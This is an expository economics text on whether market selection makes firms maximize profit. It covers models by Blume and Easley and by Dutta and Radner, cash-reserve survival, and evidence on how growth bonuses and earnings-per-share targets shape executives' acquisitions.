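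Edith Penrose, from whom Marris took the idea that management limits growth, objected in 1952 to comparing firms with evolving organisms. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she thought that any theory of the firm had to include conscious motives such as the pursuit of profit, which these comparisons left out. She also objected on political grounds, because the comparisons made the growth of big business look natural and even inevitable. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called that growth "merely a survival of the fittest."

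Penrose believed that businessmen usually seek profit, but she objected to deriving their behaviour from selection. Her objection is unfair to Alchian in one respect, because his random travellers were a deliberate simplification to which he later added imitation and experiment. But she was right that selection does not explain where good policies come from, since somebody has to think of a policy, such as using four workers, before competition can reward it.

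### Do firms keep to their policies?

Suppose the twenty drug makers each pick a new output at random every year. One that happens to make five units earns $2,350 and may expand, but it is no more likely than the others to make five units next year, so its profits do not make that choice more common. Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour lasts and spreads. If a firm does well by accident, other firms may have nothing to learn from it.

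A firm's long life is not good evidence that its policy is sound. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead and the players are even again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A century-old business might have survived through the same kind of luck, and nobody can judge this without knowing how many businesses started out.

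Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, attributed persistence in firms' behavior to routines, a firm's established ways of doing things. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that employees can use it but could not fully write it down. A firm therefore tends to repeat what it did before, though it may look for something new when results are poor. Routines help selection by carrying a profitable policy from one year to the next. They also slow it, since rivals cannot copy a routine exactly and a firm may keep one that is no longer profitable.

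Firms that search only when results are poor may settle on a policy far from the best one. In a 1971 article, Winter studied firms that keep a rule as long as it satisfies them. His argument that the industry still reaches the competitive result relies on an "innovating remnant", a few firms that keep experimenting even when they are satisfied.

### Do profitable firms grow?

Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) tests the argument mathematically. In its basic model, each firm has one owner and cannot borrow or sell shares, so it buys inputs with money kept from past sales. It sells the resulting output one period later. Each firm follows its own decision rule, which may or may not maximize profit, and the owner decides how much of the revenue to spend and how much to leave in the firm.

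How fast a firm grows depends on its return and its owner's patience. Blume and Easley measure patience by a discount factor, β, the weight the owner gives to well-being in the next period relative to this one. In their simplest case, the owner reinvests a fraction β of the firm's revenue. If each dollar of inputs brings in r dollars of revenue, the firm's capital is multiplied by βr each period.

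Suppose two owners both leave 95% of revenue in their firms. One firm maximizes profit and takes in $1.10 a year for each dollar of capital, while the other takes in $1.08. Their capital grows by 4.5% and 2.6% a year. If they start out equal, the maximizer will be 2.5 times as large after fifty years.

Blume and Easley prove a general result of this kind. Suppose that the owners are equally patient, that the maximizer never earns less than the other firm would with the same money, and that it earns more by at least some fixed proportion infinitely often. If the other firm's returns do not improve with size, its share of all capital shrinks towards zero, even if it never makes a loss. The theorem is the best support for Friedman's argument, and it goes beyond Alchian's test of positive profit.

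If the maximizer's owner left only 93% of revenue in the firm, however, its capital would grow at 2.3% and it would lose ground to the firm that earned $1.08. Selection in this model favors firms whose capital grows faster, and that growth depends only partly on profit. Marris's managers therefore have an advantage when they retain more profit than shareholders would like.

Some firms never face this kind of selection. In the model, a firm that is the only producer of some good cannot disappear, whatever its decision rule, because the price would rise without limit as output shrank. In other cases, the most profitable firm has no reason to expand. For example, a drug maker that is alone in its town and earns $2,350 from five units would lower its profit by making a sixth.

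### Does the best policy stay the best?

Nelson and Winter obtained Friedman's result in a model where prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. But they warned that a rule's relative profitability may depend on market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink.

Blume and Easley give an example with two firms that both maximize profit. The first turns one unit of input into a unit of good x and a tenth of a unit of good y, while the second makes almost nothing but y. Consumers want the two goods together. If the first firm has too much capital, x becomes plentiful and cheap, so the firm loses money. The second firm then ends up with too much capital, y becomes cheap, and that firm loses money.

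These swings die out if consumers readily substitute one good for the other, but never stop if consumers are less willing to do so. In one intermediate case, Blume and Easley's equations imply that the first firm's share of capital alternates between about 36% and 79%, while the efficient share is about 54%. Consumers therefore never get the best mix of goods, even though only profit maximizers remain.

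With more firms, the outcome can be worse. Another example has four firms, which make the following amounts from one unit of input.

| Firm | Good x | Good y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient. If firm 1 used 90% of a unit of input and firm 2 used the rest, they would make 0.905 of x and 0.19 of y, more of both goods than firm 3 makes. A split of 30% and 70% would likewise do better than firm 4. Yet when consumers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, only firms 3 and 4 survive.

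This can happen because prices swing so widely. If y is almost worthless one year and x the next, firm 3 earns 10% less than firm 1 in the first year and 50% more in the second, so its capital grows by 35% more over the two years. Firm 1 is better suited to steady prices, but prices never become steady.

Firms 1 and 2 could drive out the others by merging, since a single owner would divide the capital between their two methods. Without a merger, even a good invention may fail. Blume and Easley simulated an economy of only firms 3 and 4, then added an entrepreneur with firm 1's method. She lost her capital even when she began with a third of all the capital in the economy.

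Blume and Easley chose these examples to show what is possible, and many goods are easier to substitute than x and y. But the examples support a complaint that the economist Tjalling Koopmans made in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximization because of selection, he wrote, they "should postulate that basis itself". A model of the selection process would include the swings, which a model that began with profit maximizers in equilibrium would leave out.

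Selection can also be too slow to leave only maximizers. The maximizer that earned $1.10 against $1.08 would take about 38 years to become twice as large as a rival that started at the same size, and tastes or technology could change several times in that period. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes work by Carroll and Harrison, whose models of competing organizations took a very long time to settle. In many cases stronger strategies failed to replace weaker ones that had become established early. These problems arise even without uncertainty about profits. Dutta and Radner showed that such uncertainty can make profit maximizers more likely to fail.

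### Does outside money go to the best firms?

Investors could speed up selection by moving their money to the most profitable firms. Blume and Easley added a market in which people can lend to one another and owners of capital can invest in any firm. If everyone foresees prices correctly, nobody funds a badly run firm, so it never opens. Such firms are then kept out by investors' foresight rather than by selection.

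If some investors are mistaken, badly run firms can last as long as those investors have money. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his savings into a firm that produces a fifth less than another firm could from the same input. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody's forecasts were right. Those are not the actual prices while the first investor has money, so she divides her investments wrongly and may earn less than he does. She ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than about 99.94% of it.

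The result depends on how the second investor divides her money, and Blume and Easley note that under other rules she could win from any starting point. She would also win if she correctly anticipated the effects of everyone else's mistakes, as long as both investors saved at the same rate. Blume and Easley consider it unreasonable to assume that a market contains someone who can do this.

### How close to the maximum?

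Some of the predictions economists want do not require anyone to be a maximizer. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker pointed out that even people who choose at random have to stay within their budgets. Suppose that shoppers with $100 each spend a random share on bread, half on average. They buy an average of 25 loaves when a loaf costs $2 and 20 when it costs $2.50. Even if each shopper receives an extra $12.50 when the price rises, enough to buy 25 loaves and as much of everything else as before, the average falls to 22.5.

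Becker extended the point to firms. When wages rise, firms that use a lot of labour may no longer cover their costs, so an industry will tend to hire fewer workers whatever its managers intend. This weakens the evidence that Friedman considered most important. If random behaviour would also make sales fall when prices rise, a fall in sales is little evidence that anyone maximizes.

To predict how much an industry will produce, economists need to know how close firms come to maximum profit. Alchian's version of the selection argument holds up better here than Friedman's. A firm that keeps losing money will close unless somebody pays to keep it open, but how far a firm can fall short of the best attainable profit depends on its slack. In the example used for Baumol's model, the most profitable output is 30 units, and the slack equals the best attainable profit if the owners will accept a profit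 of zero.

| Fixed cost ($) | Best attainable profit ($) | Outputs that avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 2 to 58 units |
| 800 | 100 | 20 to 40 units |
| 875 | 25 | 25 to 35 units |
| 899 | 1 | 29 to 31 units |
| 900 | 0 | 30 units |

A manager who insists on producing the 50 units that maximize revenue will survive only when fixed costs are $100, but one who cuts output when she has to, like Baumol's sales maximizer, can survive in every case.

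An isolated monopoly may keep its slack indefinitely. *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) models a monopolist with mistaken beliefs about future costs and demand. The monopolist earns less than it could, but its long-run profit stays positive unless its beliefs are, by Leoni's measure, infinitely far from the truth. If a rival with accurate beliefs enters, the monopolist's profit shrinks towards zero unless its own beliefs become accurate.

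Easy entry can remove almost all slack. In the model in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo 2009), a new firm enters every period, even when there is no profit to be made. It picks an output at random, never changes it, and closes once its total losses exceed its total profits. Luo proves that when the cost of entry is low enough and each firm is small enough relative to the market, the industry eventually reaches a state in which the survivors almost certainly produce very close to their most profitable outputs and have nearly the best technology and market conditions.

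This supports Enke, who limited his claim to firms in active competition. But Luo assumes an endless supply of entrants who do not care about losses, and Penrose would have asked why anyone would keep starting such firms. Luo's surviving firms also never adjust, so if demand shifted, selection would have to start again with new entrants.

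## Can profit maximizers be the firms that fail?

A firm with variable earnings needs cash to get through bad years, but owners who want the highest profit may take that cash out. In Blume and Easley's basic model, which has no uncertainty, the more profitable of two equally patient firms outgrows the other. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner 1999) adds random earnings and bankruptcy, and reaches the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In its model, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms with other policies may last forever.

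### A reserve that can run out

The firm in the model holds a cash reserve. Its earnings, which may be negative, go into the reserve, and payouts to its owners and investors come out. In the simplest version, yearly earnings are normally distributed with mean m and variance s, and are independent from year to year. The firm fails as soon as its reserve reaches zero.

Suppose a company starts with $10 million and earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. It loses money in about three years out of ten.

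Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of everything the firm pays out. They reject the present value of earnings as a definition because a manager could maximize it by never paying anything out, and investors would get nothing.

### Why the profit maximizer fails

Keeping a dollar in the reserve makes failure less likely, but the owners give up having it today. Its value to them in the reserve depends on how much cash is already there. At an interest rate of 5%, an extra dollar in the example is worth about $8.10 when the reserve is almost empty, $3.20 when it holds $2 million and $1.11 when it holds $6 million. It is worth exactly a dollar when the reserve holds about $8.4 million. The owners therefore do best to take nothing while the reserve is below this ceiling and to take any cash above it. Since the company starts with $10 million, they take $1.6 million at once.

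Ernst, Imerman and colleagues (2014), in *A martingale approach to the question of fiscal stimulus*, give a formula for the ceiling. If r is the interest rate, let γ₁ = (−m + √(m² + 2rs))/s and γ₂ = (−m − √(m² + 2rs))/s. The ceiling is

b = ln(γ₂²/γ₁²) / (γ₁ − γ₂).

Because of the ceiling, the company is never safer than it was at $8.4 million. From there, a run of losses may empty the reserve before it refills. The chance is small, but the company faces it again after every recovery, so such a run eventually comes. Dutta and Radner proved that the company fails with probability one and that the expected time to failure is finite.

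In the example, the company's expected life is about 121 years, and 44% of such companies would last a century. At an interest rate of 10%, the ceiling falls to $5.7 million and the expected life to about 28 years. At 2%, they rise to $12.2 million and about 890 years. The interest rate matters so much because it determines how much the owners care about a distant failure. At 5%, a dollar due in a hundred years is worth less than a cent today.

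The ceiling exists because an extra dollar in the company adds less to its yearly earnings than the interest the owners could get elsewhere. This is a substantial assumption by Dutta and Radner. Ernst and colleagues report that if a company's earnings and risks both grew in proportion to its size, its owners would either let it grow without limit or take out all the money at once. Blume and Easley's profit maximizers can keep growing partly because their returns don't decline with size.

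### Firms that can last forever

Suppose the company instead pays out a constant amount w each year for as long as it has cash. If w is less than m, its reserve tends to grow, and the losses needed to ruin it become larger and less likely. The probability that it never fails is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s],

where y is the starting reserve. If w is equal to m or greater, the probability is zero. The table applies this to the example and adds the expected profit at 5% interest.

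| Policy | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting forever | Expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $0.5 million a year | 92% | 92% | 9.6 |
| Pays $0.9 million a year | 54% | 39% | 15.2 |
| Pays $1 million a year | 38% | 0% | 15.9 |
| Maximizes profit | 44% | 0% | 21.6 |

The company that pays $0.9 million gives up 30% of the highest possible profit for a 39% chance of lasting forever. Over the first century, the one that pays $1 million has both a lower profit and a lower chance of survival than the profit maximizer. Departing from profit maximization therefore helps a firm survive only if it leads the firm to keep more cash. Baumol's sales maximizer would probably be in more danger than a profit maximizer, because it gives up earnings to sell more. Marris's managers retain profit but spend it on expansion, which protects the company only if the expansion is profitable.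 The managers of Jensen's oil companies would have come closer to protecting their firms if they had kept the cash instead of buying department stores.

### Who would finance them?

Investors may back a founder who does not maximize profit, as long as the company offers them as much as they could get elsewhere. Suppose that starting the company has an unrecoverable cost of $2 million, so the founder has to raise $12 million in all, and that investors can get payouts with a present value of $1.20 per dollar elsewhere. They will then want $14.4 million from this company. A founder who maximizes profit could offer up to $21.6 million, which leaves slack of $7.2 million. A founder who plans to pay $0.9 million a year offers $15.2 million and gets the money, but one who plans to pay $0.5 million does not.

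The slack exists because good companies are scarce. If there were enough companies like this one to absorb all the available money, investors could demand $1.80 per dollar, and only profit maximizers would get funded. But companies differ, so investors run out of the best ones and move on to worse ones. The last company they are willing to finance sets the market return, and founders with better companies can meet that return without maximizing profit. Dutta and Radner show that slack also exists when there are no unrecoverable costs, because the best companies would then want almost no money at the highest return they could pay.

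They also describe a policy that works with very little slack. The founder pays investors a fixed share (two-thirds in the example) of every payout a profit maximizer would have made, and leaves the rest in the company instead of taking it as pay. When the profit maximizer would have failed, this company may still have cash. From then on it pays out less than its average earnings, so it has some chance of lasting forever, and the investors have received the market return.

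Even if new companies keep entering, the share of profit maximizers among all companies tends to zero. Suppose that each year investors finance ten companies that maximize profit and ten that pay $0.9 million a year. Since the profit maximizers last 121 years on average, their number levels off at about 1,200, when as many fail each year as start. About four of each year's ten other companies never fail, so the number of these companies grows without limit.

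This happens very slowly. After a century the two groups in the example are about the same size. Profit maximizers still make up a fifth of all companies after a thousand years and 3% after ten thousand, and no industry stays the same for that long. A higher interest rate would make the profit maximizers fail sooner, but it would also make the alternative harder to finance. At 10%, the company that pays $0.9 million a year is worth $8.3 million, less than the $12 million it costs to set up.

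### Raising more money

Real companies that run out of cash can ask their owners for more. *Optimal dividends and capital injection under dividend restrictions* (Lindensjö and Lindskog, 2019) analyses when the owners should agree, assuming that raising each dollar costs them k dollars, with k greater than one. They should rescue the company every time if k is no greater than the value of the first dollar in an empty reserve, and otherwise let it fail the first time it runs out of cash. *Optimization of capital injections and absolutely continuous dividend payments* (Guérin, Mata and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of companies, including ones whose average earnings and risk depend on their reserve.

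In the example, the first dollar is worth about $8.10. Raising a dollar rarely costs nearly that much, so these owners would almost always rescue their company. Owners of a weaker company, with average earnings of $0.2 million and the same variance, would let it fail if raising a dollar cost more than about $1.21. So when raising money is fairly cheap, the profit maximizers that fail are mostly those with poor prospects, which is closer to what Friedman expected.

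Dutta and Radner anticipated this objection. They argue that the costs of refinancing, such as legal fees and harsher terms, might rise with each rescue. A profit maximizer will need rescuing repeatedly, so its owners would eventually prefer to close it. This is plausible if investors take repeated trouble as a sign that the company is bad. But investors in the model know what the company earns on average, so they have no reason to think worse of it after a run of bad luck.

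Regulators can unintentionally change whether owners rescue a company. Insurance companies may have to hold a minimum reserve before they pay dividends, and a high minimum makes rescuing them less attractive. Lindensjö and Lindskog show that a high enough minimum stops owners from rescuing a company they would otherwise always have rescued. In the example, if raising a dollar costs $2, this happens when the required reserve passes about $41 million.

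### Imitation and takeovers

Competition would also remove the slack if other founders could copy the best company instantly and without limit, since investors would then have no reason to finance anyone who did not maximize profit. Dutta and Radner point out that any delay in copying leaves some slack. But a short delay leaves only a little, so a founder can keep little extra cash and has only a small chance of lasting forever. Their theorem still holds when imitation is fast because it concerns the infinitely long run.

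Takeovers are a more serious problem, since the survivors become more attractive to raiders the longer they last. Suppose the company that pays $0.9 million a year has built up a reserve of $30 million. Its shares are worth about $17.9 million, the present value of its expected payouts. A buyer could take out $21.6 million in cash on the first day and still own a company worth $20 million. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of the model and suggested that the cost of a takeover battle would allow managers to accumulate some excess cash. In this example, that cost would have to be more than $20 million to protect the company. Survivors in their model therefore need either very strong defences or an owner who will not sell, such as a foundation.

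### Rivals

The companies described so far do not affect one another's earnings. De Angelis, Gensbittel and Villeneuve (2023), in *Nash equilibria for dividend distribution with competition*, study two equally efficient companies that suffer the same random shocks. When one fails, the other becomes a monopolist and earns more. If one starts with more cash, the poorer company pays out any cash above the usual ceiling, as it would without a rival. The richer one keeps enough cash to ensure that the other fails first. If they start with equal reserves, neither wants to pay a dividend first, because that would leave it with less cash than its rival.

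Both companies in this model maximize profit, so a large reserve does not prove that a company has another aim. Rivalry makes the richer company safer for a while, but once it is alone, it returns to a fixed ceiling on its reserve and eventually fails unless its owners put in more money.

Murto and Terviö find that a profit-maximizing firm that is short of cash will almost surely close voluntarily before anyone forces it to. They also find that cash shortages distort prices in the industry, which keeps some firms open that it would be more efficient to close.

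The answer can also depend on whether one looks at the number of firms or at their wealth. In *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization* (Dutta and Sundaram, 2001), members of two groups meet at random and risk bankruptcy each time. One group tries to maximize the expected profit from each meeting, and the other tries only to survive it. Neither group disappears. The survival seekers always make up more than half of the population, but the profit maximizers always hold at least half of the wealth. The survival seekers can make up nearly the whole population, and the profit maximizers can hold nearly all the wealth.

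### Where profit and survival agree

Mathematicians who studied insurance companies originally asked how likely the companies were to be ruined. In the 1950s, according to Lindensjö and Lindskog, Bruno de Finetti suggested asking instead how much a company could expect to pay in dividends. Friedman treated the two questions as nearly the same when he wrote that profit maximization summarizes the conditions for survival.

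In Dutta and Radner's model, maximizing profit and maximizing the chance of survival lead to the same choices only when a company is short of cash. Suppose a company can choose each year between a project that earns $1 million on average with a variance of 4 and one that earns $1.2 million with a variance of 8. A manager who wanted only to survive would always choose the safer project, which has the higher ratio of average earnings to variance, and would never pay anything out. A profit maximizer with an almost empty reserve does the same. As the reserve grows, the profit maximizer becomes more willing to take risks, and once the reserve reaches a ceiling, it chooses the riskier project and pays out every extra dollar. An economist who observed only struggling companies could easily mistake profit maximization for the way to survive.

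So the selection criterion in this model is having cash left, and profit is a proxy for it. Investors select on profit at the start, but they require only the market return, and after that a company survives as long as it has cash. This is closer to Alchian's test of positive profit than to Friedman's test of maximum profit.

Dutta and Radner's conclusion also requires some founders to keep more cash than a profit maximizer would. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, found that people may do this even when they want only money. Each subject set a ceiling on a cash account whose balance rose or fell at random several times a second. The computer paid the subject anything above the ceiling, and the account went bankrupt if it ran out. Each round ended at a random moment and any cash left in the account disappeared, so subjects earned only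 what the computer had paid out.

When the most profitable ceiling also gave a good chance of survival, subjects moved towards it. When it did not, they kept setting the ceiling too high, which lowered their expected earnings. Caution would have led them to set it lower, because cash left in the account was at risk and cash taken out was safe. In a supplement to the paper, Oprea calculates that a moderately cautious person should have set a ceiling of 2 or 4 points where a person indifferent to risk would have chosen 7. More likely, subjects confused keeping the account alive with earning money from it. If managers make the same mistake, some of the longest-lasting companies will be run by managers who tried to maximize profit and got it wrong.

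## What do managers of large companies pursue?

Economists cannot directly observe what managers are trying to achieve. A manager who keeps too much cash in a company may want it to survive, or may want to maximize its profit and misjudge how to do it. Economists therefore study what boards reward and how managers behave when the rewards change. The evidence suggests that many managers pursue growth largely because it raises their pay, and that many also pursue next year's earnings per share.

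### Does growth raise a manager's pay?

Larger companies pay their chief executives more, a pattern economists have documented since the 1950s. This does not show that a chief executive can get a raise by enlarging the company. A board might set her pay according to the company's size when it hired her and the performance of its shares since then, in which case large companies would still pay more, but she would gain nothing by expanding hers.

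Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, tried to separate these possibilities. They studied American chief executives who had held their jobs for at least three years, analysing each year from 1997 to 2002 separately. Among executives whose shareholders had earned similar returns, they tested whether those who had expanded their companies more were paid more that year. One measure of expansion was growth in the number of shares, which rises when a company issues shares to buy another business and falls when it buys back its own.

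The quarter of executives whose companies had increased their number of shares fastest were paid about a third more than the bottom quarter. The difference was about a fifth for growth in sales per share and a quarter for growth in assets per share. Executives whose companies shrank did not take a pay cut. Pay also rose with the part of shareholders' returns that came from a higher share price, but not with the part that came from dividends, which make the company smaller.

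Bebchuk and Grinstein describe how this can distort a decision. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a company worth $1 billion and will receive another 1% next year. He can buy a second company of the same size by issuing as many new shares as already exist. If the share price doesn't change, his present shares are still worth $10 million, but next year's grant is worth $20 million instead of $10 million. He gains from the purchase as long as it lowers the share price by less than a third.

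Bebchuk and Grinstein stress that boards may have good reasons to raise a chief executive's pay after a company grows. A larger company may need to give her stronger incentives, and it may cost more to replace her. Their results show that managers who want higher pay have a reason to expand, but not that this is why managers expand.

### Is talent worth more in a larger company?

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) explains the link between executive pay and company size without assuming that managers pursue size. In its model, companies compete for chief executives who differ in talent. A manager who can raise a company's value by 1% is worth ten times as much to a company ten times as large, so the largest company hires the best manager, the second largest hires the second best, and so on.

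Let S(n) be the value of the nth largest company, T(n) the talent of the nth best manager and w(n) that manager's pay. Each company compares the cost of a slightly better manager with the value that manager would add, so in equilibrium

w′(n) = C · S(n) · T′(n),

where C measures how much talent matters. Company values are roughly proportional to 1/n. Gabaix and Landier use a mathematical theory of extreme values to argue that near the top T′(n) is proportional to −n^(β−1), and they put β at about two-thirds. The right-hand side is then proportional to −n^(−4/3), which makes pay proportional to n^(−1/3), the cube root of company size.

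The largest company is therefore about 250 times as valuable as the 250th and pays its chief executive about six times as much. The difference in talent is tiny. Replacing the 250th company's chief executive with the best one would raise its value by only 0.016%, or $4 million for a company worth $25 billion.

In Gabaix and Landier's model, if every large company becomes six times as valuable, talent is worth six times as much to all of them, and pay rises sixfold. American chief executives' pay and the market value of large American companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that the two also moved together afterwards. Company values fell by 17% and pay by 28% in 2007–09, then values rose by 19% and pay by 22% in 2009–11. But Gabaix and Landier admit that their model does not fit the period from 1936 to 1970,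 when pay hardly changed. They also chose the parameter β to match the observed relationship between pay and size, so the model's cube-root relationship between the two is not an independent prediction.

In this model a chief executive gains nothing by buying another company, because the market pays for talent and the purchase doesn't make the executive more talented. Bebchuk and Grinstein's results seem to contradict this, but boards may be judging talent by growth. One way to check is to look at growth that the executive did not cause.

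Hummels, Munch and Zhang (2026), in *Using Global Shocks to Understand the Level and Structure of Executive Compensation*, used Danish records that match workers to their employers. They found that outside trade shocks that made a firm larger and more valuable also raised its chief executive's pay. They explain this with a model in which larger firms gain more from an able manager, and estimate that abler chief executives add over 100 times their own pay to the value of their firms. An earlier account of such shocks, for a 2018 seminar at the University of Oslo, concluded that firms were paying managers for good luck, and that bad luck made managers more likely to lose their jobs. Keller and Olney (2017), in *Globalization and Executive Compensation*, likewise found that American executives' pay rose after export shocks unrelated to their talent or actions.

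Paying for luck is not necessarily a mistake, because a board may have to match other firms' offers if an export boom makes every exporter willing to pay more for managers. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* reports that boards rely more on pay for luck in industries where chief executives' skills transfer easily between firms, as this explanation implies, but that the market for talent does not explain the overall rise in pay. Size may also be a proxy for market power. Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout (2026), in *Manager Pay Inequality and Market Power*, attribute 45.2% of managers' pay, on average, to market power.

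### Bonuses for reaching a size

Some boards promise executives bonuses for growth. *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions* (Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,200 of the largest American companies each year from 2007 to 2017. About a third of top executives had bonuses that depended on the company's size, nearly always measured by revenue. Fewer than 3% of these contracts excluded revenue from buying other companies.

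In 2015 the drug company AbbVie bought a smaller one, Pharmacyclics. AbbVie's chief executive had a $1.8 million bonus that depended partly on revenue, and AbbVie narrowly reached the revenue target only because it could count Pharmacyclics's sales. AbbVie's shares fell by about 4% when it announced the deal.

In the whole sample, 21% of companies made an acquisition in a given year. The figure was about 4 percentage points higher when all of a company's top executives had size bonuses than when none did. Bakke and colleagues argue that the pattern of these extra deals points to the bonus:

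- Most of the extra deals were worth less than 2% of the buyer, which is enough to matter when the target is growth of a few percent. Executives with size bonuses were not more likely to make very large acquisitions.
- They completed acquisitions of publicly traded companies about 27 days faster than other buyers.
- They were 8% less likely to complete a deal in the last quarter of the financial year, when few of the new company's sales would count towards that year's target.

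Somebody who simply enjoyed running a big company would probably prefer big acquisitions, and would not care in which quarter they closed.

Movements in the dollar provide a better test. When the dollar weakens, an American exporter's foreign sales are worth more in dollars, so its managers get closer to a revenue target without doing anything. Bakke and colleagues found that in years when the dollar fell by at least 5%, exporters whose executives had bonuses tied to company size made fewer acquisitions, compared both with other exporters and with companies that had such bonuses but did not export. Exporters without these bonuses made slightly more, perhaps because they had more cash. A manager who wanted a larger business for its own sake would have no reason to buy fewer companies because exchange rates had raised the sales figures.

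The acquisitions seem to have been bad for shareholders. When companies with bonuses tied to company size announced a deal, their shares fell by an average of 0.21% relative to the market, while other buyers' shares rose by 0.64%. The executives still gained, because the acquisition added an average of $212,000 to the payout from each bonus contract, while the fall in the share price cost them about $18,000 on their shares and options. Among companies that would otherwise have missed the bonus target by 5% or less, about 30% passed it because of the acquired sales.

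In *Discussion of Bakke-Kronlund-Mahmudi-Virani*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Groen-Xu (2024) asked whether boards intended these effects. If boards want growth, the executives may just be carrying out their wishes. Bakke and colleagues reply that boards are unlikely to want deals that lower the share price. But a board may have good reasons to offer the bonus without wanting the acquisitions. For example, Bloomfield's work on disclosure suggests that revenue-based pay can make rivals retreat. Boards do not seem to learn much from the results, however. They were more likely to introduce size bonuses after a successful acquisition, but no more likely to drop them after a bad one.

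### When pay stopped following size

A change in American disclosure rules gives the best evidence on whether managers want size or the pay that comes with it. From early 2018, public companies had to publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the median employee. Dasgupta, Shu and Zhu (2025), in *CEO Incentives and Acquisitions*, followed 1,215 companies from 2012 to 2022 and compared those whose first reported ratio was above the median of 87 with the rest.

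The companies with high ratios became more careful about raises. Before the rule, each 1% of growth in their assets went with about 0.29% more pay for the chief executive. Afterwards it went with about 0.12% more, 60% less than before. The link between pay and a rising share price weakened by 87%, but a falling share price still reduced pay as much as before. Companies with low ratios showed no significant change.

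The chief executives of high-ratio companies then made fewer acquisitions worth more than $150 million and more small ones, relative to the other companies. The market's reaction to their large deals improved by 1.8 percentage points, and its reaction to their small deals worsened by 1.9 points.

Dasgupta and colleagues explain this with a model of how managers spend their time. Suppose a small acquisition costs $100 million and is equally likely to raise or lower the buyer's value by $20 million. A large one costs $1 billion and is equally likely to raise or lower it by $100 million. The manager can find out which by examining the deal, but examining both would take more effort than he thinks worthwhile. He receives $1,000 for each million dollars the company expands by, and gains or loses $8,000 for each million dollars of value the company gains or loses.

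A bad large deal costs him $800,000 for the lost value but earns him $1 million for the extra size. He would buy the large company whatever he learned, so he doesn't examine it. A bad small deal costs him $160,000 and earns him only $100,000, so he examines the small company. If the payment for size falls by 60%, to $400, a bad large deal leaves him $400,000 worse off, so he examines the large company and buys the small one without examining it. The weaker reward for a rising share price doesn't affect this choice, because examining a deal helps him only by avoiding losses.

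A second manager has the same contract but also enjoys running a larger company, and values each extra million dollars of size as much as another $500 in pay. The table shows how a bad deal affects each manager, in thousands of dollars.

| | Small deal, before the rule | Large deal, before the rule | Small deal, after the rule | Large deal, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | −60 | +200 | −120 | −400 |
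| Also enjoys size | −10 | +700 | −70 | +100 |

Before the rule, both managers examine small deals and accept every large one. After it, the manager who enjoys size does the same, but the manager who wants only money starts to examine large deals. Dasgupta and colleagues found a change like the second manager's, which suggests that many managers who had pursued size did so for the money it brought.

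The average high-ratio company made only about 0.027 fewer large acquisitions a year, or one fewer for every 37 companies. Companies in the sample averaged 0.62 acquisitions a year, about half of them large, so the drop was perhaps a tenth of the large deals. Companies still made most of their large acquisitions after the reward for size was cut by 60%. Some were presumably good deals that any manager would have made, and others may have come from managers who enjoy running a larger company or who were too optimistic about what they were buying.

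The study also has weaknesses as a test of motives. Publicity about high pay could have made directors and executives more careful about large deals even if pay had not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the same companies over time but not necessarily the same managers, so new chief executives with different aims could explain part of the change.

In a summary for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that how chief executives earn their pay matters more than how much they earn. But in a 2023 study by Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, the directors and investors surveyed thought that financial incentives motivate chief executives less than a sense of being paid fairly and recognition for their achievements. The two views are compatible to some extent, because an executive may want a raise mostly as a sign of recognition, and would then still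 respond to a change in how raises are earned.

### Next year's earnings per share

Managers also pursue earnings per share (EPS), a company's accounting profit divided by its number of shares, which is a closer proxy for profit than size is. Ben-David and Chinco (2026) argue in *The Max EPS Paradigm for Corporate Finance* that chief executives make most of their major financial decisions with next year's EPS in mind, and work out what a rational manager with that aim would do.

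Their main example is a project that costs $100 million and will bring in $4 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, that income has a present value of $50 million, so the project would destroy $50 million of value. But suppose the company pays for the project with cash that earns 3% in government bonds. Next year it gains $4 million of income and gives up $3 million of interest. Earnings rise by $1 million and the number of shares stays the same, so a manager who wants the highest earnings per share approves the project.

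She would instead reject the project if she had to sell new shares to pay for it and those shares sold for 20 times their annual earnings. Each $100 of new shares would have to bring in $5 of earnings to keep EPS constant, so the project would need to earn $5 million next year, but it would earn only $4 million. A manager who wanted a larger company would accept the project however he paid for it, while one who maximized present value would reject it either way.

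An EPS maximizer also differs from an empire-builder in what she does with spare cash. If she could otherwise only buy government bonds yielding 3%, and the company's shares earn 5% of their price, she does better to buy back shares, which shrinks the company and raises its EPS. She may also reject excellent projects that pay off late. A drug that costs $100 million, earns nothing next year and then earns $20 million a year forever is worth about $231 million at a discount rate of 8%, but it would lower next year's EPS.

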